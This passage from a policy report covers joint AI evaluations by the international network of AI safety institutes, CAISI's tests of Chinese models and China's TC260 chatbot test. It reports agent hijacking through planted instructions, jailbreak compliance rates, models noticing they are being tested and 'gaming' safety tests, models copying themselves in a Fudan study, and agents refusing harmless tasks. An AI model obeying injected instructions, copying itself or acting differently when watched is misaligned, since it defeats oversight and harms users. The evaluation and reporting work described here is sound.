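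On a set of grade-school maths problems, the model scored 96.4% in the American institute's test, 94.8% in Britain's and 89.9% in Singapore's. The teams shared their code and the model's full answers, and traced the gap to small differences in how much they let the model write and how their software picked out its final answers. With those differences fixed, Singapore's score rose to 96.2%.

The three teams couldn't remove the differences on the second benchmark by fixing code. It tests reading comprehension and includes questions the text doesn't answer, to see whether the model makes something up. The Americans scored the model at 82.7 out of 100, the Singaporeans at 77.5 and the British at 73.3. The American team had spent extra time refining its instructions and asked the model to reason step by step, while the other two used basic instructions. All three scores are correct, but they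 measure how well the model does with different amounts of help.

This finding complicates the use of test scores in diplomacy. A government could make a foreign model look nine points worse than its own by putting less work into the instructions, while still describing its method truthfully.

The American institute also ran a third benchmark in 14 languages. The model did best in English and much worse in Yoruba and Swahili.

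### Ten languages and an unreliable judge

The second test, published for the Paris summit in February 2025, examined whether safeguards work outside English. Singapore and Japan led this work. *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* (Vij, Chua and colleagues, 2026) gives the full results. The institutes translated more than 6,000 prompts and put them to two downloadable models, Mistral Large from France and Google's Gemma 2. The prompts covered privacy, violent crime, non-violent crime, intellectual property and jailbreaks, which are attempts to talk a model out of its safety rules. A third model judged the answers, and people at the institutes checked its judgements.

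On average, people found 85.1% of one model's answers acceptable and 73.7% of the other's. Safeguards were usually weaker in other languages than in English, by up to about 10 to 15%. The models did worst on jailbreaks. In Japanese, Korean and Kiswahili, at least one model responded acceptably to only about half of them.

The judge was less reliable than its users would want, disagreeing with people on 18.9% of the Japanese answers, 15.0% of the Telugu ones and 10.6% of the Mandarin ones. Often the model opened with a warning but then gave harmful help, and the judge rated the answer acceptable because of the warning.

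Sometimes the right answer depended on the country. Canadian reviewers, who checked the Cantonese answers, pointed out that a prompt about T.S. Eliot's *The Waste Land* no longer tested respect for copyright under Canadian law, because the copyright had expired there in 2016. Two honest institutes could therefore follow the same instructions and still mark the same answer differently.

The International Network of AI Safety Institutes' *Improving Methodologies for AI Model Evaluations Across Global Languages* (2025) describes a separate set of hacking tests led by Britain. The British institute ran Mistral Large on Cybench, a public set of 40 hacking challenges, in English and Korean. It also ran the model on an internal French benchmark of 13,000 prompts, with ten attempts at each. This time the members agreed on instructions and software in advance, which made the results quicker to review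 than in November.

### Testing agents

The third test, in July 2025, covered AI agents equipped with software tools. The Network published it to accompany a meeting in Vancouver, according to the European Commission's *AI Office contributes to the third-joint testing exercise* (2025). All members except the United States took part.

Singapore led the work on fraud and leaks of sensitive information. Seah, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Advancing Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains*, describe 156 tasks, which the institutes translated from English into eight other languages. Some tasks were openly harmful, such as finding a fake passport. Others were innocent but easy to get wrong. In one, the agent had to post tweets from a file, one of which contained a password.

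The two agents passed about 46% and 23% of the tasks on average. These figures overstate how dangerous the agents were, because an agent also failed if it refused a harmless task or couldn't use its tools. In English, about 30% of the harmless tasks ended in that kind of failure. A few times, an agent appeared to notice that the situation was simulated. The Singaporean team used two judge models this time, and they disagreed with people on 15% to 41% of tasks, depending on the judge and the language.

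Britain, Australia and the EU's AI Office ran the hacking tests on two other models, changing one setting at a time. Raising the amount of text an agent could process from 2.5 million tokens (short chunks of text) to 5 million made almost no difference. Making the output more random worsened one model's results but not the other's. Seah and colleagues call the affected model E, while UK AISI's *International joint testing exercise*, a summary of the same work, calls it F, so one of the two accounts must have the labels the wrong way round.

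Repeated attempts mattered much more. On an easier set of 79 hacking tasks, one model solved 45 on some of its ten attempts but not on others, and the other model did the same on 39. Both scores therefore depended heavily on how testers counted the attempts.

### Who ran the models

*Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (Adan, Wiaterek et al., 2026) reviews the reports on all three tests and records what each institute did.

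| Institute | Tests it helped lead | Tests in which it ran models |
|---|---|---|
| Singapore | 3 | 3 |
| United Kingdom | 3 | 3 |
| United States | 1 | 1 |
| Japan | 1 | 1 |
| Australia | 0 | 2 |
| France | 0 | 1 |
| South Korea | 0 | 1 |
| EU AI Office | 0 | 1 |
| Canada | 0 | 0 |
| Kenya | 0 | 0 |

Kenya's role in the tests grew. In the second test, its staff checked and analysed the Kiswahili answers. In the third, they also wrote ten new tasks on fraud, phishing and impersonation, but Singapore ran those tasks on its own platform and scored them by its own method. Adan and colleagues argue that a country can contribute a lot to a test in this way without gaining the ability to repeat it or to decide what it measures.

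The reports may cover the leaders' work more fully than everyone else's, and they don't show whether Kenya asked for a bigger role. Canada's record is very close to Kenya's, so money can't be the whole explanation.

Rank within the Network doesn't follow closeness to the United States either. Singapore, which has no defence treaty with the United States, led all three of these tests. Canada is one of America's closest allies, but there is no record of it running a model in any of them. Skill and willingness to do the work seem to have mattered more.

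India's absence hampered the Network's third test. The judge models were least reliable in Telugu, Hindi and Kiswahili. The first two are major Indian languages, and the Network had no Indian institute to help design the scoring.

### The 2026 guidance

Adan and colleagues found no fourth joint test by October 2026. The Network has moved on to writing guidance. In February 2026 it published eight points of agreement, including setting a test's purpose in advance and reporting enough detail for others to repeat the test. It finished its first best-practice document in time for a meeting in Seoul that summer, according to UK AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026).

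*Best Practice* (2026), from NAAIMES (the initials of the Network's new name), is for outside evaluators who use existing tests that software can mark. It advises them to first write down what they want to measure and why, then pick a test that measures it and isn't too easy for the newest models. They should also check a sample of any automatic marking against human judgement, and look for signs that a model cheated, for instance by finding the answers online, or realised it was being tested.

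The most specific advice is about elicitation, which means getting a model to show what it can do. An evaluator with 100 questions might use 3 to get familiar with the model, 72 to improve the instructions and settings, and the last 25 only for the final score. Evaluators who tune their instructions on the same questions they use for the final score will overstate the model's ability. NAAIMES calls this one of the most common and consequential mistakes in elicitation.

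Under the guidance, evaluators should choose the number of attempts, the instructions and the amount of computing to suit their purpose, and record their choices. Two laboratories could follow it and still report success rates of 5% and 92% for the same model, though readers could now see why. That is probably as much as ten institutes could usefully agree on. Fixed settings would also have dated quickly. In the third joint test, a bigger token budget brought little benefit, but the guidance already refers evaluators to later British work in which bigger budgets led to more successful hacking.

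The document doesn't cover how to build a new test or how to interpret the results, although the founders had named interpretation as a priority in 2024. It also leaves out the topics that matter most to governments worried about frontier AI: attacks on safeguards, most of the problems specific to agents, how likely a model is to misbehave, and how much a model helps a person do something dangerous. Members intend to work on agents next.

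Even within this narrow field, the Network hasn't settled whether cheaper versions of a test are good enough, or what an evaluator with little money should do first. The French institute suggests starting with light tests and asking what result would change a decision. Nobody has a good way to measure whether a model has detected that it is being tested when its output doesn't mention it. In February, members also left open the basic question of whether evaluators need a theory of how an ability could lead to real harm.

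Secrecy has more to do with alliances. In *What information should AI evaluators share?*, published by Canada's industry department (ISED), the Canadian institute argues for giving enough detail for others to understand and trust a result, but withholding dangerous material such as questions about biological weapons or working jailbreaks. Somebody then has to decide which foreign governments may see that material, and allies will usually come first.

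The Australian government's *Best practice for automated evaluation of large language models* (2026) is a poor marker of allegiance. It draws heavily on NIST AI 800-2, a draft from the American standards agency, but also on British and Singaporean tools, and one note refers to the EU's code of practice. Australia issued the guidance under its own name, and anyone, including a laboratory in Beijing, can read and use it without being observed.

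### Why the Network dropped "safety"

At a meeting in San Diego in December 2025, the Network became the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. Britain became its coordinator, to help shape its work. Hersey and Yoo (2025), in *Global AI safety network latest to drop ‘safety’ from name*, reported the new name based on a draft document. The next day, the UK government's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward* confirmed the name and attributed it to the Network's long-term priorities and the pace of AI development.

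The other members may have adopted Washington's vocabulary to keep the United States in the network, because the word "safety" in its name was becoming awkward for American officials. In February 2025 Vice President JD Vance told the Paris summit that hand-wringing about safety would not win the AI future. That June the US AI Safety Institute became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, or CAISI. The next month the United States was the only member to miss the third joint test, although the others used CAISI's version of Cybench.

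The other reading is that the Network narrowed to what it did best. Its earliest work is good evidence for this. In November 2024, when Joe Biden was still president, the institutes described their first test as an exercise in method that wasn't meant to produce new findings about safety. The second and third tests had the same emphasis. "Measurement, evaluation and science" fairly describes what members had been doing all along.

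But the second reading doesn't explain the name change. Most members had no objection to the word "safety", and the Singaporean, Canadian and Australian institutes still had it in their names in 2026. Britain had dropped it in February 2025, when it renamed its institute the AI Security Institute. But the Network could have kept the word and still described its work accurately. The members more likely chose the new name to keep the Americans comfortable, though the focus on method mostly came earlier.

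The United States stayed in the Network, and its standards agency published the Network's February agreement in NIST's *International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation, and Science Publishes Consensus Areas*. It is harder to say whether it stayed because of the new name. CAISI was only weeks old at the time of the third test, so the United States may have been absent because of reorganisation rather than politics.

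The change did some harm, though probably not much. Jackson (2024) reported in *UK, US, EU Authorities Gather in San Francisco to Discuss AI Safety* that the San Francisco meeting had also dealt with risk assessment and AI-generated content, and came with more than $11 million for research on AI-generated content. In the British announcement a year later, the word "safety" appears only in the Network's old name, and the stated benefits are trust, jobs and growth. Governments that want to discuss the dangers of frontier AI now have less reason to do so through the Network.

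### What members get

Most of the Network's methods are public. The Network has released its reports and guidance, and Singapore put the test questions from the language exercise online. A country outside the Network can copy nearly all of this for free.

Contact between staff is harder to copy. Singapore corrected its maths score because American and British engineers went through the code and answers with its team. These contacts also lead to further projects. After the third test, the Singaporean and South Korean institutes ran a joint study of how agents leak data during 12 routine office and web tasks. *An Evaluation of Data Leakage Risks in Tool-Using LLM Agents* (2026) presents the study partly as a way to share expertise. Members can also lend each other private material, as France did with its hacking benchmark.

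Belonging to the Network doesn't give members such as Kenya and Canada access to unreleased models. Anyone could download the models in the first two tests, and the reports on the third don't describe any of its models as unreleased. The American and British institutes have tested models from OpenAI and Anthropic before release, but under their own agreements with those companies. Some AI companies told CFG they chose to work with the British institute because it did the best work.

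A benefit this small gives a country little reason to change its foreign policy to join, and members have not had to stay out of other groups. If the Network marks allegiance at all, it does so through the founders' choice of whom to include, which is better evidence of whom they trusted in 2024 than of the chosen countries' loyalties. That could change if members began to share secret tests or accept one another's results, because outsiders would then be at a disadvantage.

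### Three plans from 2024

The 2024 policy brief that discussed China's counterparts also compared three ways for safety institutes to work on standards, rating each on how fast it could respond to new technology, how legitimate it would look and how much expertise it would have.

| Who takes part | Speed | Legitimacy | Expertise | Example of a suitable standard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The Seoul signatories | High | Low | High | Safety thresholds for frontier models |
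| The United States and China, perhaps with the other signatories | Medium | Medium | High | Plans for responding to incidents |
| All countries, through SC 42 | Low | High | Low | Shared methods for studying how models work inside |

Each of the three plans has a drawback. A group of mostly rich, friendly countries can agree quickly, but China and others may reject its standards. Adding China would bring in the other leading AI power, but it would require difficult diplomacy and closed-door talks that leave out most poorer countries. SC 42 has the broadest membership, but it is slow and depends on general standards bodies that may lean too heavily on industry. *The Role of AI Safety Institutes in Contributing to International Standards* recommends using all three at once for different kinds of standard.

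The Network's membership is close to the first plan, with Kenya added. Its work has been slower than hoped for in the brief. Members were impressively quick to run three tests in nine months, but their first guidance document came 20 months after the launch, which is longer than ISO's shortest schedule for a full standard. They also haven't agreed on safety thresholds, the brief's main example of what such a group could do well, so having similar allies evidently isn't enough to produce agreement on acceptable risk.

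The other two plans have gone ahead separately. The United States and China hold direct talks about testing, outside the Network. Singapore has taken its project on testing generative AI to SC 42, of which China is a member.

That lets China influence the methods without joining the Network, but its influence may come late. If a Network member submits a finished specification, Chinese experts will mostly be voting on choices that others have already made. Moving first is an advantage, as it was in the telecommunications disputes Krasner studied, and China could have reason to oppose a test method that its own engineers consider good.

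## Government tests of rival countries' models

CAISI, the American institute in the Network, published at least six assessments of Chinese models between September 2025 and September 2026. Most of what it measured would be useful to any government. But its first two reports also scored how closely the models followed the Chinese Communist Party's line, while China requires its own chatbots to pass a test that favors following that line.

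### The first report on DeepSeek

CAISI began with R1, R1-0528 and V3.1, three models from the Chinese developer DeepSeek. It compared them with three OpenAI models and one Anthropic model on 19 benchmarks, according to NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks*. DeepSeek's models are open-weight, so anyone can download their weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, and run the models on their own computers.

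The best American model beat DeepSeek's V3.1 on almost every benchmark and solved over 20% more of the tasks in software engineering and hacking. CAISI also tested agent hijacking, in which an attacker plants instructions in something an AI agent reads, such as an email. Agents built on R1-0528, the company's most secure model, were on average 12 times more likely than American frontier models to obey the attacker. With a common jailbreak, R1-0528 complied with 94% of openly malicious requests, compared with 8% for the American models.

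The political test had 190 questions on Chinese history and politics, in English and Chinese, according to the security news site iHLS. DeepSeek's models repeated four times as many inaccurate or misleading Chinese Communist Party narratives as the American models did. Ticong (2025) reported in *DeepSeek AI Models Are Easier to Hack Than US Rivals, Warn Researchers* that DeepSeek's V3.1 repeated such narratives 5% of the time in English and 12% in Chinese, compared with 2–3% for American models.

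Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said these results showed why "relying on foreign AI is dangerous and shortsighted". CAISI had tested only one company's models, from one country. His claim went well beyond that evidence, since it would also apply to a French model.

### How the tests changed

| Models and date of report | Capability | Security and harmful requests | Party narratives |
|---|---|---|---|
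| DeepSeek R1, R1-0528 and V3.1, September 2025 | Behind the best American models on almost every benchmark | Much easier to hijack and jailbreak | Four times as many as American models |
| Kimi K2 Thinking, December 2025 | Best Chinese model yet, but behind the American leaders | Not reported | About 26% of talking points in Chinese, 7% in English |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro, May 2026 | About eight months behind | Not reported | Not reported |
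| GLM-5.2, July 2026 | Similar to an American model six months older | Mixed | Not reported |
| Kimi K3, July 2026 | Hacking only: well behind the American leaders | Did not stop attempts at hacking tasks | Not reported |

The Beijing company Moonshot AI developed Kimi K2 Thinking. CAISI found it about as censored in Chinese as DeepSeek's R1-0528, the most censored model from China it had tested, but only minimally censored in Spanish and Arabic. CAISI had added questions since the DeepSeek report, so the two reports' scores aren't comparable.

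GLM-5.2, from the Chinese developer Z.ai, did much better in security tests than DeepSeek had. In CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026), none of 31 publicly known hijacking attacks worked on the model. Attacks that CAISI developed specifically for it sometimes succeeded, and more easily than against American closed models. GLM-5.2 refused most openly malicious requests about hacking. But it never refused any of ten tasks that involved building an attack without a stated malicious purpose, and it answered more sensitive biological questions than the American models did.

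CAISI and the British institute jointly tested Kimi K3 and published their results a week after Moonshot released the model. Their *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) describes a test in which the model had to carry out a 32-step attack on a simulated company network. It reached step 17 on average, against 28.5 for the best American models, and finished the attack in one of ten attempts. *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026) notes that CAISI, in an assessment published on 17 September, found GLM-5.3 to be the strongest open-weight model at hacking.

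The score for party narratives therefore disappeared from at least three reports in a row, even though the White House's 2025 AI Action Plan had asked CAISI to look for Chinese talking points and censorship. CAISI may have had more urgent things to test as freely downloadable models became better at hacking, but it kept using national labels. NIST now calls the centre CAISSI, in keeping with the federal government's switch from "artificial intelligence" to "super intelligence", which *What AI's rebrand to 'super intelligence' means for the Pentagon* (Terrill, 2026) describes. The centre published all of these assessments under its old name.

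### Were the comparisons fair?

DeepSeek's results depended heavily on which American models it was compared with. It trailed the best closed models. OpenAI's gpt-oss, the best-known open American model, was the only open-weight one in the comparison, so it was the closest match to DeepSeek in how people could obtain and use it. In scores that CAISI later published beside Kimi's, DeepSeek V3.1 beat gpt-oss on six of eight benchmarks and lost only on the two for hacking.

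Cost comparisons depend even more on the reference model. In 2025, CAISI found that an American model could match DeepSeek for 35% less. *AI standards institute sounds alarm over DeepSeek* (Axios, 2025) identified that model as GPT-5 mini. For its comparison with DeepSeek's V4 Pro, CAISI (2026) explained that it excluded American models that performed significantly worse or cost significantly more per token, which left only GPT-5.4 mini. V4 Pro was cheaper on five of seven benchmarks. It is a good sign that CAISI published this result even though it undercut the earlier message that DeepSeek's models were expensive to use.

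DeepSeek and CAISI also disagreed about how far behind V4 Pro was. On DeepSeek's own benchmarks, it matched American models that were about two months old, while on CAISI's it matched GPT-5, which was about eight months old. Anticipating suspicion that it had picked unflattering tests, CAISI stated that it had committed to its benchmarks before seeing the results. Two of the nine benchmarks were not public, which makes it harder for a developer to train on the answers but also stops outsiders from checking the scores.

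CAISI combines the scores using a method from the statistics of school exams. Each model has an ability θ and each task a difficulty δ, and the model solves the task with probability 1/(1 + e^−(θ − δ)). CAISI finds the values that best fit all the results, then converts ability to a scale on which a 200-point increase roughly triples the odds of success. V4 Pro scored 800 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 1,260. The gap multiplies the odds by about 13, so on a task that V4 Pro has an even chance of solving, GPT-5.5 should succeed about 93% of the time.

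A single ability score hides a lot of variation. On one set of maths problems V4 Pro scored 97% to GPT-5.5's 100%, but on a set of hacking challenges it scored an estimated 32% to GPT-5.5's 71%. CAISI gave each of five subjects equal weight. A laboratory that gave maths most of the weight could report a much shorter delay from the same data.

The most serious problem is how CAISI tested safeguards. For GLM-5.2, it used the American models through their developers' cloud services, with the extra filters that ordinary users face, but downloaded the Chinese models and ran them on its own servers without such filters. CAISI acknowledged that Z.ai's own service might give different results, especially for security and safeguards. It justified testing without filters by saying that a company hosting the model itself would get it that way. That is a sensible way to measure what an open-weight release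 makes available, but it doesn't show that Chinese developers train their models less carefully. For the capability tests, CAISI switched off the American filters so that refusals wouldn't lower the scores.

Eric Hartford, who develops open-weight models, objected in October 2025 that CAISI had presented ordinary weaknesses in DeepSeek as a security threat without finding a backdoor or spyware. This is a fair criticism of how officials presented the report, but it does less to undermine the measurements, because an agent that is easy to hijack is dangerous even if its developer meant no harm.

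### China's own test for chatbots

China introduced political requirements for chatbots before CAISI existed. In 2023 the government ordered developers to make their models follow "core socialist values", as The Washington Times (2025) reported. The rules cover services offered to the public in mainland China. In February 2024 TC260, the national cybersecurity standards committee, published TC260-003, a technical document that made the requirement measurable.

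TC260 listed 31 risks in five groups. The first group, content that violates core socialist values, contains eight. Some of these are political, such as inciting people to overthrow the socialist system or damaging the country's image, while others, such as promoting terrorism, would be on most countries' lists. The other four groups cover discrimination, commercial wrongdoing, violations of individual rights, and unreliable answers in sensitive fields such as medicine.

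Providers build their own banks of test questions, update them at least monthly, and either assess themselves or hire someone else to do it. The document sets minimum numbers.

| What the assessor checks | Smallest sample | Result required |
|---|---|---|
| Training data, read by people | 4,000 items | At least 96% acceptable |
| Answers to general test questions | 1,000 from a bank of at least 2,000 | At least 90% acceptable |
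| Questions the model should refuse | 300 from a bank of at least 500 | At least 95% refused |
| Questions the model should answer | 300 from a bank of at least 500 | No more than 5% refused |

The last requirement stops a developer from passing by making its chatbot refuse everything political. The questions the chatbot should answer must cover China's political system, history, ethnic groups, and heroes and martyrs, among other subjects, so it needs acceptable answers on many sensitive topics.

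The 90% pass rate is more lenient than it looks. Each of the eight risks in the first group needs at least 50 questions, so together they could make up as few as 400 of the 2,000. A model that got half of those 400 wrong and everything else right would still score 90%. The separate refusal test would probably catch such a model, and regulators can run their own tests.

A recommended national standard, GB/T 45654-2025, adopted this approach and took effect on 1 November 2025. It has practical force because regulators expect a security assessment before they register a public chatbot.

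### Which parts a neutral laboratory could repeat

A laboratory in Brazil could download GLM-5.2 and repeat most of CAISI's work on public benchmarks without adopting any American political views. The same would be true of the hijacking tests if CAISI shared its private material, because the laboratory would only have to check whether the agent did what the attacker wanted. Harmful-request tests need more judgement, since someone has to decide which requests a model should refuse. But the United States and China both want models to refuse help with terrorism, so they would agree on many of those decisions.

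The Brazilian laboratory could also repeat the count of party narratives if it had the questions and the marking instructions, but it would be counting narratives that an American agency chose. CAISI looked only for the Chinese government's positions, so a model that repeated misleading American ones could still score perfectly. The measure still isn't arbitrary, because some of the narratives make claims that historical evidence can refute, and a government is entitled to warn its citizens about these.

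China's test also mixes technical steps with political judgments. Any laboratory could draw 1,000 questions at random, ask several people to mark the answers and calculate a pass rate, but it couldn't decide what damages China's image without knowing what the Chinese authorities think. TC260 doesn't provide a common question bank, so two assessors who follow the document could also reach different results for the same model.

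The United States also has political criteria for AI. A July 2025 executive order requires the language models that federal agencies buy to be "ideologically neutral" and treats diversity, equity and inclusion as an ideology to keep out. The order applies only to government purchases, while China's requirements cover every chatbot offered to its public. CAISI has agreed with the American government's purchasing agency to support evaluations for USAi, a federal AI service, so CAISI's methods may come to affect what agencies can buy.

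The Chinese and American political tests are much harder to reconcile than the management standards or test methods that countries share. An answer that passes in China because it repeats the official position may count against the model at CAISI. A model could avoid some of this conflict by answering differently in different languages. Kimi K2 Thinking followed the party line far more in Chinese than in English, Spanish or Arabic, so its answers might satisfy Chinese regulators while seeming fairly open to most foreigners. Moonshot may not have planned this, since Chinese training data could produce the same pattern.

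### What other testers found

Independent tests mostly support CAISI's findings on capability. The UK AISI put GLM-5.2 four to seven months behind the best closed models on hacking, which fits CAISI's comparison with a model released four months earlier. *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, Barry's analysis for the research group Epoch AI, put GLM-5.3 six to seven months behind. The UK AISI and Barry describe the gap as one between open and closed models, whereas CAISI usually presents it as one between China and the United States. The data fit either description because the leading open models are Chinese and the leading closed ones American, but the two descriptions lead to different policies. If openness is the problem, an American company that released an equally capable open model would pose much the same risk.

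The security company Irregular found that GLM-5.3 completed 3 of 13 complex attack scenarios at least once, the best result Irregular had recorded for an openly available model. The model also repeatedly ignored instructions in separate tests, according to AsiaOne's *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say* (2026). Chinese models have also recently come close to American ones in how often they recognise that they are being tested. Chow (2026), in *Like US models, Chinese AI is learning to ‘game’ safety tests*, reported that this rate had risen from almost nothing within a few months. This makes good behaviour in a test weaker evidence that either country's models are safe.

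Tests of political content are more sensitive to the tester's choices. An audit by the group Policy Genome put seven questions about the war in Ukraine to six models from different countries. DeepSeek was largely accurate in English and Ukrainian, but several of its Russian answers endorsed Kremlin talking points or added misleading details, according to the think tank CEPA. A tester who used only English would have missed this. *Hawkish AI?*, by Reynolds, Jensen and Atalan, tested DeepSeek on more than 400 imaginary international crises. DeepSeek's choices were similar to those of other models that earlier studies had found prone to escalation. That group included one of Meta's Llama models, so hawkishness wasn't unique to Chinese models.

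One study measured a possible effect of censorship by checking whether code was secure, which testers in any country can do without judging anyone's politics. In November 2025 the security company CrowdStrike asked DeepSeek R1 to write computer code and added irrelevant details that the Chinese government would consider sensitive. The share of code with serious security flaws rose from 19% to about 27% when the request mentioned Tibet. The hawkish Washington think tank FDD (2025) presented the study as evidence of growing espionage risks, but CrowdStrike hadn't shown that the effect was intended, and it may be an accidental result of training the model to avoid certain subjects.

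Chinese institutions test foreign models too. Researchers at Fudan University reported in December 2024 that a Llama model had copied itself in 50% of trials and a model from China's Alibaba in 90%. The Shanghai AI Laboratory's *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2025) put American and Chinese models through the same tests for seven kinds of risk, including hacking and deception, and found that none had crossed its red lines. Neither study made the Chinese models look safer than the American ones.

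The China Academy of Information and Communications Technology, a government research institute, tested 15 Chinese models in July 2025. It rated nine as medium risk, three as low risk and one as controllable, according to ChinAI's *CAICT launches 2026 AI Safety Evaluations*. Most of the detailed results were anonymous. CAISI, by contrast, names the developers, which helps buyers but also makes its reports more useful as propaganda.

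### Did the tests lead to bans?

The best-known bans on DeepSeek came before CAISI published its first evaluation on 30 September 2025, so its evaluations could not have caused them. Italy's data protection authority moved to block the service in January 2025. By early February, Taiwan and Australia had banned it from government devices and several South Korean ministries had blocked it. The Czech government followed in July.

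These governments were mainly worried that DeepSeek's app sends users' data to China, where the authorities might demand it. *DeepSeek Unmasked*, a report by the US House Select Committee on China, raised the same concern, alongside censorship and copying. CAISI's tests can't settle the data concern because they were run on downloaded weights, not the app. A ministry that uses the app would send its data to China however well the model did on a benchmark, but it could avoid this by running DeepSeek on its own servers.

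Restrictions on DeepSeek are weak evidence of allegiance to the United States, although many of the countries that imposed them are American allies or partners. Keeping an app off official phones is easy, and a country might do it without wishing to please Washington. Some governments also treated American services the same way. Italy blocked ChatGPT for about a month in 2023, and in January 2025 India's finance ministry told staff not to use ChatGPT or DeepSeek for official work. South Korea's privacy regulator suspended new downloads of DeepSeek that February and allowed them again in April, after the company changed its privacy policy. The regulator was evidently willing to accept a Chinese service that met its conditions.

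CAISI may have had more influence on what allied institutes test. Britain joined it in assessing Kimi K3. Japan's institute published its own evaluation of GLM-5.3 on 30 October 2026, six weeks after CAISI's. It found that the model's ability to develop attack code was more than double that of the previous model, according to 日本時事新聞's *中国製の公開AI「GLM-5.3」、攻撃コードの能力が前モデルの2倍超 IPAのAI安全機関が評価* (2026). Japan might have tested the model even without CAISI's example, because a powerful free hacking tool would worry any government.

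People in Washington still cite CAISI's results after newer models have replaced the ones it tested. *Red Lines* (Remler, 2026), a June report for the think tank CNAS, repeated the finding that DeepSeek agents were 12 times easier to hijack. That figure came from a model released more than a year earlier, and within weeks of the report, GLM-5.2 had resisted every public hijacking attack CAISI tried. In August, *Test, Standardize, Restrict* (Remler, 2026) argued against both banning Chinese models outright and ignoring their risks. That approach requires up-to-date tests whose results can count in a model's favour.

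The House Homeland Security Committee (2026) was more suspicious. In a joint report in November, it compared Chinese models with Huawei's equipment and warned that the models' behaviour could differ from that of other models "in ways ordinary evaluations may not detect". The CrowdStrike study shows why this worry is reasonable, since few testers would think to mention Tibet in a programming task. But it also applies to any other model with hidden flaws, including an American one. If Congress worries only about Chinese models, their developers will have little to gain from doing well in an American test.

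## AI clauses in trade and technology agreements

Governments also write standards into international agreements, which can turn a preference for one country's rules into a legal duty. Several agreements signed since 2020 mention AI. Others don't, but still affect who can sell or inspect AI products and who can buy advanced chips.

### Which standards count as international

Any dispute over a national AI rule that affects imports starts with the WTO's Agreement on Technical Barriers to Trade, which binds both the United States and China. Article 2.4 requires governments to base technical regulations on international standards, including standards that are nearly complete. If a government does so for a legitimate aim, such as health or national security, Article 2.5 requires WTO judges to presume that the regulation creates no unnecessary obstacle to trade. A country that complains has to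 prove otherwise.

Peru showed in 2002 that Article 2.4 has some force. The EU allowed shops to sell only one species of fish as sardines, the one common in European waters. The UN's food standards body also allowed other species to be sold under names such as "Pacific sardines". Peru, which caught one of those other species, challenged the EU rule and won.

A lot therefore depends on which organisations count as international. Under the agreement, an international body's membership must be open to the relevant bodies of at least all WTO members. The WTO's Appellate Body ruled in 2012, in a dispute over US dolphin-safe tuna labels, that a regional conservation programme failed this test because countries could join only by invitation. ISO, IEC and the ITU pass it. The network of AI safety institutes probably wouldn't, since its ten members have published no criteria for joining.

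A government could still require AI products to pass a test the network had written, but it could rely on the presumption in Article 2.5 only if a body such as ISO republished the test. A vote at ISO against a rival's test can therefore deny the rival that legal advantage.

The EU and the United States disagree about which other standards count as international. EU law names only ISO, IEC and the ITU as international standards bodies. American officials judge an organisation by how well it follows six principles that WTO members agreed in 2000, including openness and consensus. Under this approach, a standard from the IEEE can also be international, which suits the United States because it has hundreds of private standards organisations. The United States wrote this approach into its 2018 trade agreement with Mexico and Canada.

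The WTO's rules on standards have two big gaps for AI. The stricter rules cover only goods, such as a car or medical scanner that contains AI. A chatbot used over the internet is more likely a service, and the rules for services are much looser. Enforcement is also weak. The United States has blocked appointments to the Appellate Body, which has had too few judges to hear cases since December 2019, so a government that loses a dispute can stall the case by appealing.

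### Digital agreements open to both sides

The Digital Economy Partnership Agreement (DEPA), signed by Singapore, New Zealand and Chile in June 2020, was one of the first trade agreements with an article on AI. Under Article 8.2, members "shall endeavour to promote the adoption of ethical and governance frameworks" for trusted, safe and responsible use of AI. These frameworks should take account of internationally recognised principles such as transparency and fairness. Members also acknowledge the benefits of eventually aligning their frameworks.

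In a treaty, "shall endeavour" means a government has to try. A member with a weak AI policy could easily show that it had tried, and the article doesn't name any standard, test or threshold. It does at least cover safety, which most trade agreements don't.

South Korea, an American treaty ally, became the fourth member of the Digital Economy Partnership Agreement (DEPA) in May 2024. China applied in November 2021, and the members set up a working group on its application in August 2022, but China had still not joined at the end of 2025. DEPA's data rules are harder for China to accept than its AI article. Members must let businesses transfer data across borders, with exceptions for legitimate public policy, while China requires security reviews for many such transfers. The AI article can hardly be the obstacle, because China already has an AI safety framework and could accept the wording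 without changing anything.

Membership of the Digital Economy Partnership Agreement (DEPA) is weak evidence of allegiance. China is the largest trading partner of all three founders, and they agreed to consider its application to join. The United States hasn't joined, although two of the four members are its treaty allies and Singapore is a close security partner.

The Association of Southeast Asian Nations (ASEAN) has negotiated a Digital Economy Framework Agreement, which it intends to be legally binding. Ministers announced in October 2025 that they had substantially finished it and planned to sign it in 2026. It mainly covers digital trade, payments, data and online security, but members would also cooperate on emerging topics, including AI. ASEAN's detailed advice on AI governance is in a separate, voluntary guide from 2024.

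The EU finished negotiating a digital trade agreement with South Korea in March 2025 and signed one with Singapore that May. Both agreements set firm rules on data and source code but leave AI safety mostly to each side's own law. The source-code rules still matter for safety. A government normally can't demand a foreign company's code as a condition of entering its market, but regulators and conformity assessment bodies can inspect code to check that a product obeys the law. Without that exception, the EU might have had trouble enforcing its AI Act against foreign developers.

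### CAISI and the technology deals

In 2025 the United States signed a "Technology Prosperity Deal" with three allies, the United Kingdom (18 September), Japan (28 October) and South Korea (29 October). These deals address the testing of advanced AI more directly than any of the trade agreements do.

The White House's *Memorandum of Understanding Regarding the Technology Prosperity Deal*, which sets out the deal with Britain, gives CAISI and Britain's AI Security Institute "a shared mission to promote secure AI innovation". They are to work towards best practices in standards and metrology, the science of measurement, for AI models. They also plan to improve their understanding of the most advanced models and exchange staff. The word "safety" appears in the passages on nuclear energy but not in the part on AI. The Japanese and South Korean deals pair CAISI with those countries' AI safety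 institutes for similar work on measurement and standards.

The memorandum isn't legally binding, commits neither side to spend money, and lets either government leave by giving notice. Britain didn't promise to adopt American tests, accept American results, or avoid working with China. A country with much weaker ties to Washington could have signed the same text without giving up much, so Washington's decision to offer the deal to countries it already trusted is more informative than Britain's decision to sign it.

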